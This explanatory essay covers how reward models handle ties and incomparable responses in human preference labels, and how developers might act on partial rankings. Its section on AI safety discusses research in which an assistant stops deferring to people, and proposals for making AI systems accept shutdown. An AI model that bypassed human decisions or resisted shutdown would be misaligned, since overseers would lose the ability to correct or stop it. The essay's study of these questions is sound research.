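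Training still produces scores. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. A+ has 140 wins, B has 100 and A has 60, so their scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| A over B | 50% | 36% |

The reward model ranks B against the other two, although annotators had no such ranking, and it weakens the one preference they clearly had. Optimisation can then greatly amplify this ranking. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 300, although annotators split evenly between them.

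The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' result on the Borda count implies. If nobody compares A+ with A, only even splits remain and all three scores are equal. The reward model then doesn't learn that the clearer example and friendlier opening make A+ better than A.

Annotators who can't rank two responses may not choose between them at random. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that someone with several competing scores may combine them in her head, using a weight that nobody else can see. Suppose the weight on frankness is equally likely to take any value between 0.3 and 0.7 each time she chooses. Using the scores from the earlier example, the annotator picks A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B 62.5% of the time and A+ over A every time. Given the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A+ beats A only 62.5% of the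 time. The misfit therefore doesn't depend on assuming that annotators guess at random.

### Giving ties a probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. In 1967 Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive a very small difference, so a response wins only if its advantage exceeds some threshold t. If g is the reward gap between A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − t)))

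P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(g + t))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that leaves the odds between the two preferences as they are in Bradley–Terry and adds a third outcome:

P(tie) = k / (exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) + k)

A larger k means more ties. In both models, ties are most likely when the gap is zero and become rare as it grows.

The choice of model affects what happens when a dataset has no ties. Chen and colleagues set the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means t = ln 3 and k = 2. With those values and a true gap of 1, the two models give these results:

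| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| B wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Fitted gap if annotators toss a coin instead of declaring a tie | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fitted gap if the developer discards ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |

Forcing a choice makes the preference look weaker under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove this for the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that annotators pick at random when they would have declared a tie. They also propose a correction for datasets without ties, but it needs a value for the threshold, which forced choices don't directly reveal. Discarding ties is harmless if Davidson's model is right, but inflates the estimated preference gap by almost half if Rao and Kupper's is. A developer who discards ties is therefore making an assumption about annotators,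 stated or not.

Chen and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimisation and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the ordinary method made the trained models worse. The two new versions could use the same pairs without this decline, and the ties kept the trained models closer to their starting point. Developers can therefore use tied labels they have paid for instead of discarding them.

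However, no one had labelled these pairs as ties. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and took the two with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they took the pair with the smallest reward gap according to a model they had already trained. Both procedures select responses with nearly equal scores, which is how a tie model assumes ties arise. Liu and colleagues also found that allowing for ties improved fine-tuning, but they used AI models to label the ties and name the lack of human data as their main limitation.

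These experiments can't show what happens when an annotator declares a tie because frankness and kindness conflict. Training on a tie pushes the reward gap towards zero, whatever the annotator meant by it. This is right for two equally good responses. For A and B, however, it trains the reward model to score a blunt answer and a gentle one equally, and a gap of zero leaves the odds between them the same as in the starting model.

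A tie model can represent one small improvement by placing B halfway between A and A+, so that B is within the threshold of each while A and A+ are further apart than the threshold. It fails if A++ is better than A+ by another noticeable step and the annotator still can't rank A++ against B. Each step must exceed the threshold, so A++ is more than two thresholds above A, and B can't be within one threshold of both A and A++. This case isn't unusual. Under the weights from 0.3 to 0.7, A would need four improvements of that size before the annotator preferred it to B. Allowing for random variation would make the contradiction less sharp but wouldn't remove it.

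### A fourth answer

Drago and colleagues let the annotator give any of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or she can't compare them. Some behavioural evidence supports keeping the last two separate, rather than combining them in a single "no preference" button. The paper cites Tversky and Shafir (1992), who found that people put off choosing more often when the options conflict, and Dhar (1997), who found that people also do so when the options are similarly attractive.

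In place of one score, each option has a vector of scores, one for each objective. (The paper is about an agent's sequences of actions, but the method works the same way for two responses to a prompt.) A model of the annotator turns the differences between the two vectors into probabilities for the four answers. Drago and colleagues require it to behave sensibly in extreme cases:

- If one option is far ahead on every objective, the most likely answer is that it is better.
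- If the options have the same scores, the most likely answer is "equally good".
- If each option is far ahead on some objective, the most likely answer is "cannot compare".

Their proposal is the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. For two objectives, let x and y be the first response's advantages on each, with a negative number for a disadvantage. Each answer gets a strength:

first is better = (x + y) / 2

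second is better = −(x + y) / 2

equally good = indifference parameter

cannot compare = sensitivity × |x − y| / √2 + incomparability parameter

The probability of an answer is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' strengths. The term |x − y| / √2 measures how unevenly the advantages are spread. With more than two objectives, it becomes the square root of the sum of the advantages' squared deviations from their average.

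With a sensitivity of 1, an indifference parameter of 0.5 and an incomparability parameter of 0, the model gives these probabilities:

| Advantages of the first response | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (6, 0.5) | 34% | 0% | 2% | 64% |

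A model with a single score would make the same prediction for the second and third rows, because the advantages add up to zero in both. Here the annotator probably can't compare the responses in one row and most likely finds them equally good in the other.

In the last row, the first response is better on both objectives, yet the model predicts that the annotator will say she can't compare them. This is because its prediction depends on how much the advantages differ, but not on whether they point the same way. Drago and colleagues show that this can't happen with two objectives if the sensitivity is below about 0.71. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of "first is better" in that row rises to 75%, but the chance of "cannot compare" for (2, −2) falls to 53%. With three objectives, a range of sensitivities still meets all the requirements, but with four or more, none does, so this formula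 suits only a small number of objectives.

The model is also limited in how it describes annotators who do state a preference. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of exp(x + y), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula applied to the sum of the scores. If annotators answer "cannot compare" for most comparisons with B, the model can describe A, A+ and B well. But if many state a preference anyway and split evenly, while annotators still prefer A+ to A nine times out of ten, the model fails in the same way as a single score does. If the model is right, a developer who discards every "cannot compare" answer can still learn the total score of each response correctly, but not which responses have the same total for very different reasons.

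### Why the scores are hard to learn

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

In the example, an annotator who can't compare two responses still can't when they swap places, so "cannot compare" has the same probability at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The loss for that answer is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, at both points, but it rises to −ln 0.22, or 1.54, at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex. Training that starts on one side of the hump between the two points may settle there even if the other side fits the rest of the data better.

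When training finds the best fit, the error in the predicted answers shrinks as labels accumulate. When it finds only a local optimum, the error bound includes an extra term that grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite set of convex problems. It is not known whether an efficient method exists for three.

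Even unlimited data would leave some things unknown. Labels of this kind always identify the sum of a response's scores, apart from a constant. What else they identify depends on the number of objectives:

- With one, nothing else is missing.
- With two, the labels don't show which objective is which, and the size of the conflict is known only relative to the sensitivity. Advantages of (2, −2) with a sensitivity of 1 produce the same answers as (4, −4) with a sensitivity of 0.5.
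- With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. For example, (2, −1, −1) has the same sum and the same spread as (1.73, −1.73, 0), so the two produce identical answers. In one case the first response loses on two objectives, and in the other it loses on one and ties on another.

The developer must also know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because an engineer can decide on the criteria, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, and tell the annotators. It is less reasonable when annotators compare replies to someone's first short story, because an annotator may weigh frankness, kindness, accuracy, length and things she couldn't name. A developer could try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts new labels. But finding the smallest number of scores that reproduces a given set of incomplete preferences is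 NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Language models may also require more data than is available. The identifiability proof assumes that scores are weighted sums of k known features, and it requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between options. A language model typically represents a text with thousands of numbers. With 4,000 features, the proof would require about eight million different comparisons, while a dataset the size of HelpSteer3 would be enough for about 284 features. Practical methods often work with less data than their guarantees require, but nobody can assume this in advance.

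Finally, in the model, "cannot compare" always means that objectives conflict, never that the annotator lacks information. If an annotator gave this answer because they hadn't understood a piece of code, the reward model would learn a conflict between objectives that isn't there. The incomparability parameter can account for a constant rate of such answers, but not a rate that rises with the difficulty of the prompt.

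### Other ways to learn more than one score

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking a separate question about each quality. In 2024 Josef Dai and colleagues asked annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and kept the two sets of preferences apart in training. MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as giving an overall preference, so a developer can check whether two responses tied overall because one was more helpful but less truthful, or because they were equal on both. But separate questions work only for qualities the developer has thought of.

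Other methods extract more information from ordinary comparison labels. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the labels come from several subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, in proportions that depend on the prompt. The forced choices between A, A+ and B could come from two such groups that both slightly prefer A+ to A, if one group rates B far above both options and the other rates it far below. However, forced choices can't distinguish two decided groups from undecided individuals, so a developer might build two chatbots for people who all have the same mixed feelings.

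Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each response a range of scores, and whether these ranges can represent incomparability depends on their shape. In one version, each response's scores follow a bell curve with its own average and spread. This model predicts an even split between two responses only when their averages are equal. If it predicts an even split between A and B and between A+ and B, all three averages are equal, so it must also predict an even split between A+ and A, however wide the curves are.

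Their other version gives each response a probability of receiving each of several scores, and it can fit all three results. Suppose A always scores 2, B scores 0 or 4 with equal probability, and A+ scores 3 90% of the time and 1 otherwise. A and A+ then each beat B half the time, and A+ beats A 90% of the time. This fit suggests that people disagree about B and agree about A, when the difficulty is in comparing the two. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a probability for each level of a rating scale.

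Bell curves have a further problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out to solve. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't show how large the spread is in absolute terms. They add two labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If r is the average, s the spread, and z₁ and z₂ the values of a standard bell curve that match the chances of clearing each bar, then

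s = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = low bar + s × z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average and the spread are both 1. If another response clears the low bar 69% of the time and still clears the high one 50% of the time, it has the same average but twice the spread. The extra questions are simple enough to ask annotators, but Fang and colleagues took the answers from other reward models and AI judges.

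A large spread can still mean that annotators disagree with one another, that each of them is undecided, or both. Disagreement between annotators is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators favoured different responses on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. It does not count a pair as a disagreement if annotators gave only ties or slight preferences.

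Benavoli and colleagues model an undecided annotator, who may accept both options either because she can't tell two nearly equal ones apart or because her competing scores rank them differently. They show that these causes need different treatment, since an AI system that assumes the wrong one can misjudge when to leave a decision to her.

The evidence for all these methods is uneven:

| Method | Evidence |
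|---|---|
| Tie models in direct preference optimisation (Chen and colleagues) | Language models, with ties inferred from automatic scores or reward gaps |
| Tie model for reward learning (Liu and colleagues) | Language models, with ties from AI judges |
| Range of scores (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Language models, with human forced choices |
| Range of scores with two bars (Fang and colleagues) | Language models, with human comparisons in three of four datasets but no human answers about the bars |
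| Vector of scores with four answers (Drago and colleagues) | Proofs and a small grid world |
| Several hidden scores (Benavoli and colleagues) | Proofs and simulations |

The methods that use human labels can't separate incomparability from disagreement. Other methods are designed to represent incomparability, but they have no human labels. None of these six studies trained a language model on answers from people who could choose "equally good" or "cannot compare". Researchers could collect such a dataset without new theory by giving annotators two more buttons and clear instructions on when to use each.

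## Choosing a target when preferences leave pairs unranked

Suppose annotators had a "cannot compare" button and used it when comparing the blunt response A with the gentle response B. The developer would know that people prefer A+ (the improved version of A) to A, but don't rank B above or below either. The chatbot would still have to respond to the user who shared a short story, so the developer would need a rule for acting on a partial ranking and a reason to think that people's preferences are the right training target.

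### Ranking only where every frame agrees

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off if those people choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose counting option A as better than option B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is framed. If her choices between the two conflict, the pair stays unranked. They make no claim about her underlying preferences.

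Suppose annotators' choices in three frames follow these rankings:

| Frame | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | A+ | A | B |
| Rating each response alone | B | A+ | A |
| Direct choice with a ten-second limit | A | A+ | B |

Adding a frame can remove rankings but never add them. The only ranking shared by direct choice and separate rating is A+ over A, so a developer who used just these two frames would leave B unranked against both A and A+. Adding the time limit removes this last ranking too, because A+ is longer and people who can't finish it pick A.

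When people choose consistently within each frame, as they do here, the result is a multi-utility representation with one scoring function for each frame. The share of labels from each frame no longer matters. In the earlier example, a developer could reverse the reward gap by buying more ratings, but under Bernheim and Rangel's rule the pair is unranked however many labels of each kind the developer buys.

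Requiring that annotators "never" prefer A is too strict for real labels, which contain errors. If an annotator always prefers A+ to A but misclicks 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that they will choose A at least once in 20 labels, which would be enough to remove the ranking. A developer would have to soften the rule, for example by requiring A+ to win a clear majority in every frame. This relies on errors within a frame being random.

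The rule can't rank options in a circle. If tea beat coffee, coffee beat juice and juice beat tea, the person could never choose any of them from a list of all three, yet she has to choose something. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, but picks tea when all three are on offer. Tea still beats coffee and coffee beats juice, but tea and juice are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Comparison labels come only from pairs, so they don't include the choice from three options that breaks the circle.

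Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs than theirs must sometimes treat an option the person chose from a set as worse than another option in that set. Their rule leaves few pairs unranked when framing has little effect on choices. Suppose someone asks for 30 cents to listen to an unpleasant noise after hearing a low number and 60 cents after hearing a high one. The rule can't rank listening for 45 cents against not listening, but it ranks listening for 70 cents as better than not listening and listening for 20 cents as worse. If her two answers differed by only a cent, the rule would give a ranking for almost every payment.

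All of this depends on which features belong to the option and which belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option, while the time when the person chooses belongs to the frame. By this test, the order of two responses on an annotator's screen is part of the frame, but whether the user reads or hears a response is part of the option. The readers and listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study were therefore judging different options, so their labels don't contradict each other.

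### Discarding suspect frames

A ranking that orders no pairs is useless, so Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard some frames. They imagine a man who chooses one option when someone describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, it makes sense to ignore the choice that relied on reading. Similarly, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this isn't evidence that they wanted to be hurt. In both cases the person misperceived the options. Evidence of misperception can come from the person's admission, a test of what they knew or a brain scan.

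This reasoning justifies discarding the ten-second limit, since annotators hadn't finished reading A+. It doesn't help to decide between direct choice and separate rating, because annotators read both responses in full either way. Bernheim and Rangel consider several other ways to settle such conflicts and find problems with each:

- Ask the person which frame to trust. Her answer is one more choice in one more frame, and a further question about that answer could produce another conflict.
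- Follow the more frequent choice. An analyst can invent endless variants of any frame, and a rare frame may be the one in which people understand their options best.
- Trust the simplest questions, such as one-off choices between two options. These choices can run in a circle.

Most developers in effect follow the last of these when they collect comparison labels.

A developer could still argue for rating responses separately because users normally see only one, or for having annotators choose between responses directly because a rival answer exposes faults. Both arguments rest on a judgment about what makes an opinion worth following, not on a claim that annotators misread anything. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state such judgments openly and check how much the results depend on them.

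The same difficulty arises when people change their minds. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral judgment, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. As in their kidney study, choices alone don't reveal why the person's answer changed.

### Rules for acting on a partial ranking

Suppose the developer has settled on which frames to trust and is left with the partial ranking from the earlier example, in which any weight on frankness from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable. A+ scores 1.8 and B scores 2.4 at the lower end of that range, and they score 2.6 and 1.6 at the upper end. Six rules give these results:

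| Rule | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dominated options | A+ or B | Leaves the choice between them open |
| Keep the status quo | A+ if the current draft is A or A+, B if it is B | The starting point decides |
| Maximise the worst score | A+ | Depends on how the scores are scaled |
| Randomise | A+ or B, with equal chances | Gives different answers to the same request |
| Complete the ranking by fiat | A+ if the chosen weight is above 0.45, B if it is below | Presents the developer's choice as the user's preference |
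| Ask the user | Whichever they choose | Takes time, and the question has a frame of its own |

**Avoiding dominated options.** An option is dominated if another is better at every reasonable weight, as A+ is better than A. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which keeps only options that are best on at least one scoring function. This rule can exclude compromises. Suppose response C scores 1.9 on both frankness and kindness. C isn't dominated, because neither A+ nor B beats it at every reasonable weight. But the better of A+ and B always scores at least 2.1, so the stricter rule excludes C, although some users might like a response that is moderately frank and moderately kind.

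**Keeping the status quo.** In Truman Bewley's theory, people leave the status quo only for something they definitely prefer. An assistant that followed this rule while editing draft A would move to A+ but never to B, even for a user who would have been just as happy with B. In AI training, the natural status quo is the starting model. If a developer trains only on pairs that people rank the same way under every frame, and the scores of A+ and B stay equal, then whoever built the starting model has chosen between them, probably without noticing.

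**Maximising the worst score.** This rule picks A+, whose lowest score is 1.8, over B, whose lowest is 1.6. But the choice depends on the scale of the scores, which a partial ranking does not determine. The scoring functions at weights 0.3 and 0.7 are enough to represent the whole partial ranking, because a response that is better at both weights is better at every weight in between. Adding half a point to every score at 0.7 changes no comparison at that weight, but it raises B's lowest score to 2.1 and leaves A+'s at 1.8, so the rule now picks B.

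Randomising between A+ and B with a fair coin gives an expected score of 2.1 at every weight. This is higher than the lowest score A+ gets across the weights, and higher than C's score at every weight, which is one argument for excluding C. But each user receives a single response, so someone who needed gentle feedback gets the blunt version half the time, and someone who asks twice may get two different assessments of the same story.

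A developer can complete the ranking by fiat, by choosing the weight. A weight of 0.5 trains the model to prefer A+, and a weight of 0.4 trains it to prefer B. An ordinary reward model also completes the ranking, but without anyone deciding how to rank the pairs people left unranked.

**Asking the user.** Suppose half of users want a weight of 0.3 and half want 0.7. Always sending A+ gives an average score of 2.2. If the assistant asks first and everyone answers correctly, the average rises to 2.5, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the user lowers the score by less than 0.3. The gain disappears if users give the wrong answer 37.5% of the time. Asking also does little for a user who can't say how much frankness they want, unless the question helps them work it out.

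### Ending up with something worse

Economists and philosophers have a well-known argument that rational preferences must be complete, which is a version of the money pump that Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter described to his students. Suppose a user's preferences match the partial ranking, and she will accept any swap that doesn't leave her with something worse.

1. She has A+, and someone offers her B instead. She doesn't prefer either, so she may accept.
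2. She now has B, and someone offers her A. Again she doesn't prefer either, so she may accept.
3. She now has A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers.

Someone could next offer her B−, a slightly worse version of B, and then A−, a slightly worse version of A. If both kinds of response keep getting worse at the same rate, each new offer is incomparable with what she has, so she can keep swapping indefinitely as the quality falls. A chatbot could produce this sequence if a user kept asking for another version and the chatbot compared each draft only with the previous one.

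Unlike a person with circular preferences, who prefers each swap that harms him, this user is merely allowed to make each swap, so she might never lose anything. Defenders of completeness reply that rational preferences should not even permit a series of choices that is certain to leave someone worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops this argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It relies on the assumption that what is rational now depends only on the options still ahead, not on those the person has already turned down.

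Critics reject that assumption. Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can avoid the trap by refusing any option worse than one it has previously turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the user would refuse to swap B for A. Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule of this kind the same year, in which the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. Swapping to B and then to A is worse than keeping A+, so the agent never carries out that plan, but it may still swap to B and stop.

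These replies show that incomplete preferences need not lead to a certain loss, but the agent's choices then depend on its history. If two users with identical preferences both have B and are offered A, only the one who earlier gave up A+ has to refuse. From then on she acts as though she preferred B to A. Over a long series of choices, such commitments might fill so many gaps that the agent behaves as if its ranking were complete. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent would often gain by deliberately filling the gaps in advance. Petersen argued that the gradual effect need not make the agent's behaviour complete.

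Bewley's status quo rule avoids the problem without requiring memory of earlier offers, because a person following it refuses to swap A+ for B. Bernheim and Rangel prove something similar for a planner who makes changes only when the person's choices support them. However, the planner also refuses harmless changes.

The money pump is only an argument for having some complete ranking. It supports a ranking that puts B above A+ as much as one that puts B below A, so a developer can't use it to choose which to train towards.

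### Does AI safety require incomplete preferences?

Benavoli and colleagues say that it does. They study a game, first proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an AI assistant has a plan that may improve on the current situation. It can carry out the plan, do nothing or let the person decide. They first assume that the person has a complete ranking, and prove these results about letting the person decide:

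| | Assistant is certain what the person wants | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never makes mistakes | As good as any alternative | Always best |
| Person sometimes makes mistakes | Never best | Best in some cases |

Forcing people to choose between two responses they can't compare makes them look as if they make mistakes. An assistant that is certain what they want will then stop consulting them. Benavoli and colleagues show that this problem goes away if people can say that two options are incomparable. If a person makes no mistakes, no alternative is then better on every score than letting her decide.

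This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Uncertainty alone can make it best for an assistant to consult a person who makes mistakes, even when the ranking is complete. In the earlier calculation, for example, asking the user was worthwhile as long as fewer than 37.5% of answers were wrong.

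Allowing for incompleteness also weakens the guarantee that, when the assistant is uncertain and the person makes no mistakes, letting her decide is always best. That guarantee requires her ranking to be complete. If it is incomplete, letting her decide is only undominated, meaning that no other option is better. Acting without her may be undominated too, and then the assistant has no reason to prefer consulting her.

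Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to get an AI system to accept shutdown. The system puts obeying the shutdown instruction first and considers how well it does its task only when two actions comply with that instruction equally. The ordering is "non-Archimedean" in the sense that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. It can rank every pair of actions, so the solution doesn't need incomplete preferences, though the paper mentions that the ordering could be combined with them.

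The paper gives developers a good reason to let annotators say they can't compare two responses, since an assistant may otherwise mistake their indecision for incompetence.

Thornley proposes instead that the AI system itself should have incomplete preferences. It would have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, and so no reason to give anything up to influence the timing. The debate about money pumps matters more here than when the incomplete preferences belong to users, because a system that gradually formed the missing preferences might lose this safety feature. Incomplete preferences could make AI safer in this way, but the proposal doesn't show that every safe system needs them.

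### Recovering a true preference

All the rules above take people's preferences as the target. One defense of this is that a true preference lies beneath the inconsistent answers. Economists who take this view treat some of a person's choices as mistakes, work out what she would have chosen without those mistakes, and use that as the standard. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended this approach in 2012 and called it preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on the same idea when they argue that small changes in how options are presented can leave people better off by their own judgment. In AI training, the equivalent is to estimate the bias that each way of asking adds and subtract it.

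Purification is most convincing when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. Energy companies sometimes sell identical electricity under tariffs so complicated that customers pick an expensive one, and we can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this example but reject purification as a general approach. They point out that the example works because prices rank the tariffs independently of what anyone thinks of them.

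Most cases have no such independent ranking. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A difference that large seems unreasonable, but nothing shows whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Those choices may be inconsistent, but always choosing apples and always choosing Mars bars would be equally consistent.

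Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner with settled tastes who is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who assume this use psychology to explain people's errors but take the inner agent's rationality as given.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. On this reading, purified preferences don't have to already exist in anyone's mind.

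Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences and argues that purification still fails. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever flat is better in more respects, she prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. To be consistent, she has to give up at least one of these preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which one, and her feelings about space, commuting and nature may not either. She should make her preferences precise, but until she does, an economist has no precise preference to measure.

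This objection is strong because it holds however good the data are. It applies to the choice between A+ and B if the annotator's values don't fix a weight on frankness. Thoma also warns that, in practice, analysts may fill the gap with their own values and present the result as the person's. For example, economists often assume that people "really" prefer the healthier snack. A developer who sets the weight at 0.5 because it looks neutral does much the same.

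Thoma thinks the honest options for economists are to accept partial rankings like Bernheim and Rangel's, or to openly adopt a standard that isn't purely the person's own and put it under democratic control.

### Justifying the way of asking

If there is no hidden preference to recover, the developer has to defend the process that produced the answer. Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example shows why this can't be avoided. Customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director can't simply give them what they want, because what they choose depends on how she arranges the food, and she has to arrange it somehow. They conclude that she should use the arrangement she thinks will make her customers best off.

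The designer of an annotation page is in the same position. On this second view of the target, a label deserves weight because the annotator read both responses in full, had enough time, knew what her answer was for and was free to say that she couldn't compare them. Outsiders can check these conditions, which is the view's main advantage over relying on uncheckable claims about what an inner rational agent would have chosen.

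The economist Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, has argued since 2004 that economists should value people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their preferences are consistent. A chatbot built on this principle might send both A+ and B and let the user pick. That works for two responses, but extra options are not always a benefit. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who would take strawberry jam over any other single flavour, and over nothing, but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours.

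The harder problem for this view is that two careful procedures, such as direct choice and separate rating, can both meet every condition on the list and still give opposite answers. A developer then has to leave the pair unranked or give a further reason for preferring one procedure, and that reason will probably concern what the chatbot is for.

### Replacing preferences with standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton (2024), argues that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. It proposes that an AI assistant should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on.

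A good writing tutor, for instance, explains why an ending fails and does so without humiliating the writer. That standard probably favours A+ over B even if annotators enjoy reading B more. It also explains why some preferences should not count. If people like a flattering answer, a developer who follows the tutor's standard can say that flattery is bad tutoring, a reason others can dispute, whereas one who follows preferences has to call the liking a bias and show that people have a truer preference.

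But standards can leave pairs unranked too. A good tutor is both frank and kind, and the standards for the role may not specify how to trade one against the other. People also have to be asked which standards they agree on, and their answers may depend on how the question is put. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values that should guide an AI system's answers to three divisive questions. Participants then judged which values were wiser, and about 89% felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that another interview would have produced the same values.

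Defenders of preferences can answer part of the criticism. Benavoli and colleagues cite the 2024 paper and set aside its wider philosophical challenge, but their approach already allows for values that no single score can combine. A partial ranking can represent that A+ is franker and B is kinder without ranking one quality above the other. It can't represent why either quality matters or whether it matters to a tutor, which a developer would need to know to choose between A+ and B.

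Developers who train on written principles have already partly moved towards standards, but Constitutional AI still relies on comparisons. If a principle requires feedback to be both honest and kind, the AI model has to choose between A+ and B, just as the annotator did.

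## Designing questions for preferences formed while answering

A developer who can't avoid influencing annotators' preferences can still choose how to influence them. Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did, when they tried to put a value on forests and lakes. They often use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something nobody sells, such as cleaner air. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people care about such things but have no sum of money in mind, so the survey creates the value it reports and its designers should build one they can defend.

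Gregory and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups judged a death from alcohol to be about 0.9 times as serious as their standard, so its implied cost was 100 times as high in the first group. Yet the two groups' average answers correlated at 0.94 across the causes. People apparently had views about which deaths were worse, but not about the dollar value of any of them.

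### Breaking a judgment into parts

Gregory and colleagues propose replacing the single question about money with a series of easier ones. Suppose a factory pollutes Lake Michigan. An analyst asks three to ten small groups, such as environmental campaigners and local business owners, what they care about. They might name scenery, health and fishing jobs. Each group then scores the possible outcomes for each concern from 0 to 100 and says how much each concern matters. The analyst adds up the weighted scores, converts the total into dollars and then varies the scores and weights to see which affect the result.

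The analyst also checks the answers against one another. If someone values an improvement in scenery twice as much as one in health, and the improvement in health four times as much as one in jobs, they should value the scenery improvement eight times as much as the jobs improvement. Experts supply the facts, such as how many fish died, so residents only have to judge how much those facts matter.

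An annotator could compare the blunt response A+ and the gentle response B in the same way. She would score both responses for frankness and kindness, then say how much each quality matters. If she says that weights of 0.4 and 0.5 on frankness both seem reasonable, the developer learns that she can't rank the pair because B wins at 0.4 and A+ wins at 0.5. But adding up the scores assumes that the value of one quality doesn't depend on the other, and kindness may matter more when the criticism is harsh.

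Gregory and colleagues knew of no earlier use of their method to value environmental resources. It replaces a survey of hundreds or thousands of people with detailed work by fewer than 100. They accepted that the method would influence people's values, as every method does. Its main advantage is that outsiders can see which considerations went into the answer.

### What to change in an annotation task

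The first improvement is to state how the response will be used. An annotator who doesn't know whether the user plans to send a story to a magazine has to guess, and different annotators may guess differently. Asking the user is better still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. An AI judge given the query and the person's stored memories predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8% with the same information, so the judge's errors came at least partly from how it used that information rather than from missing details.

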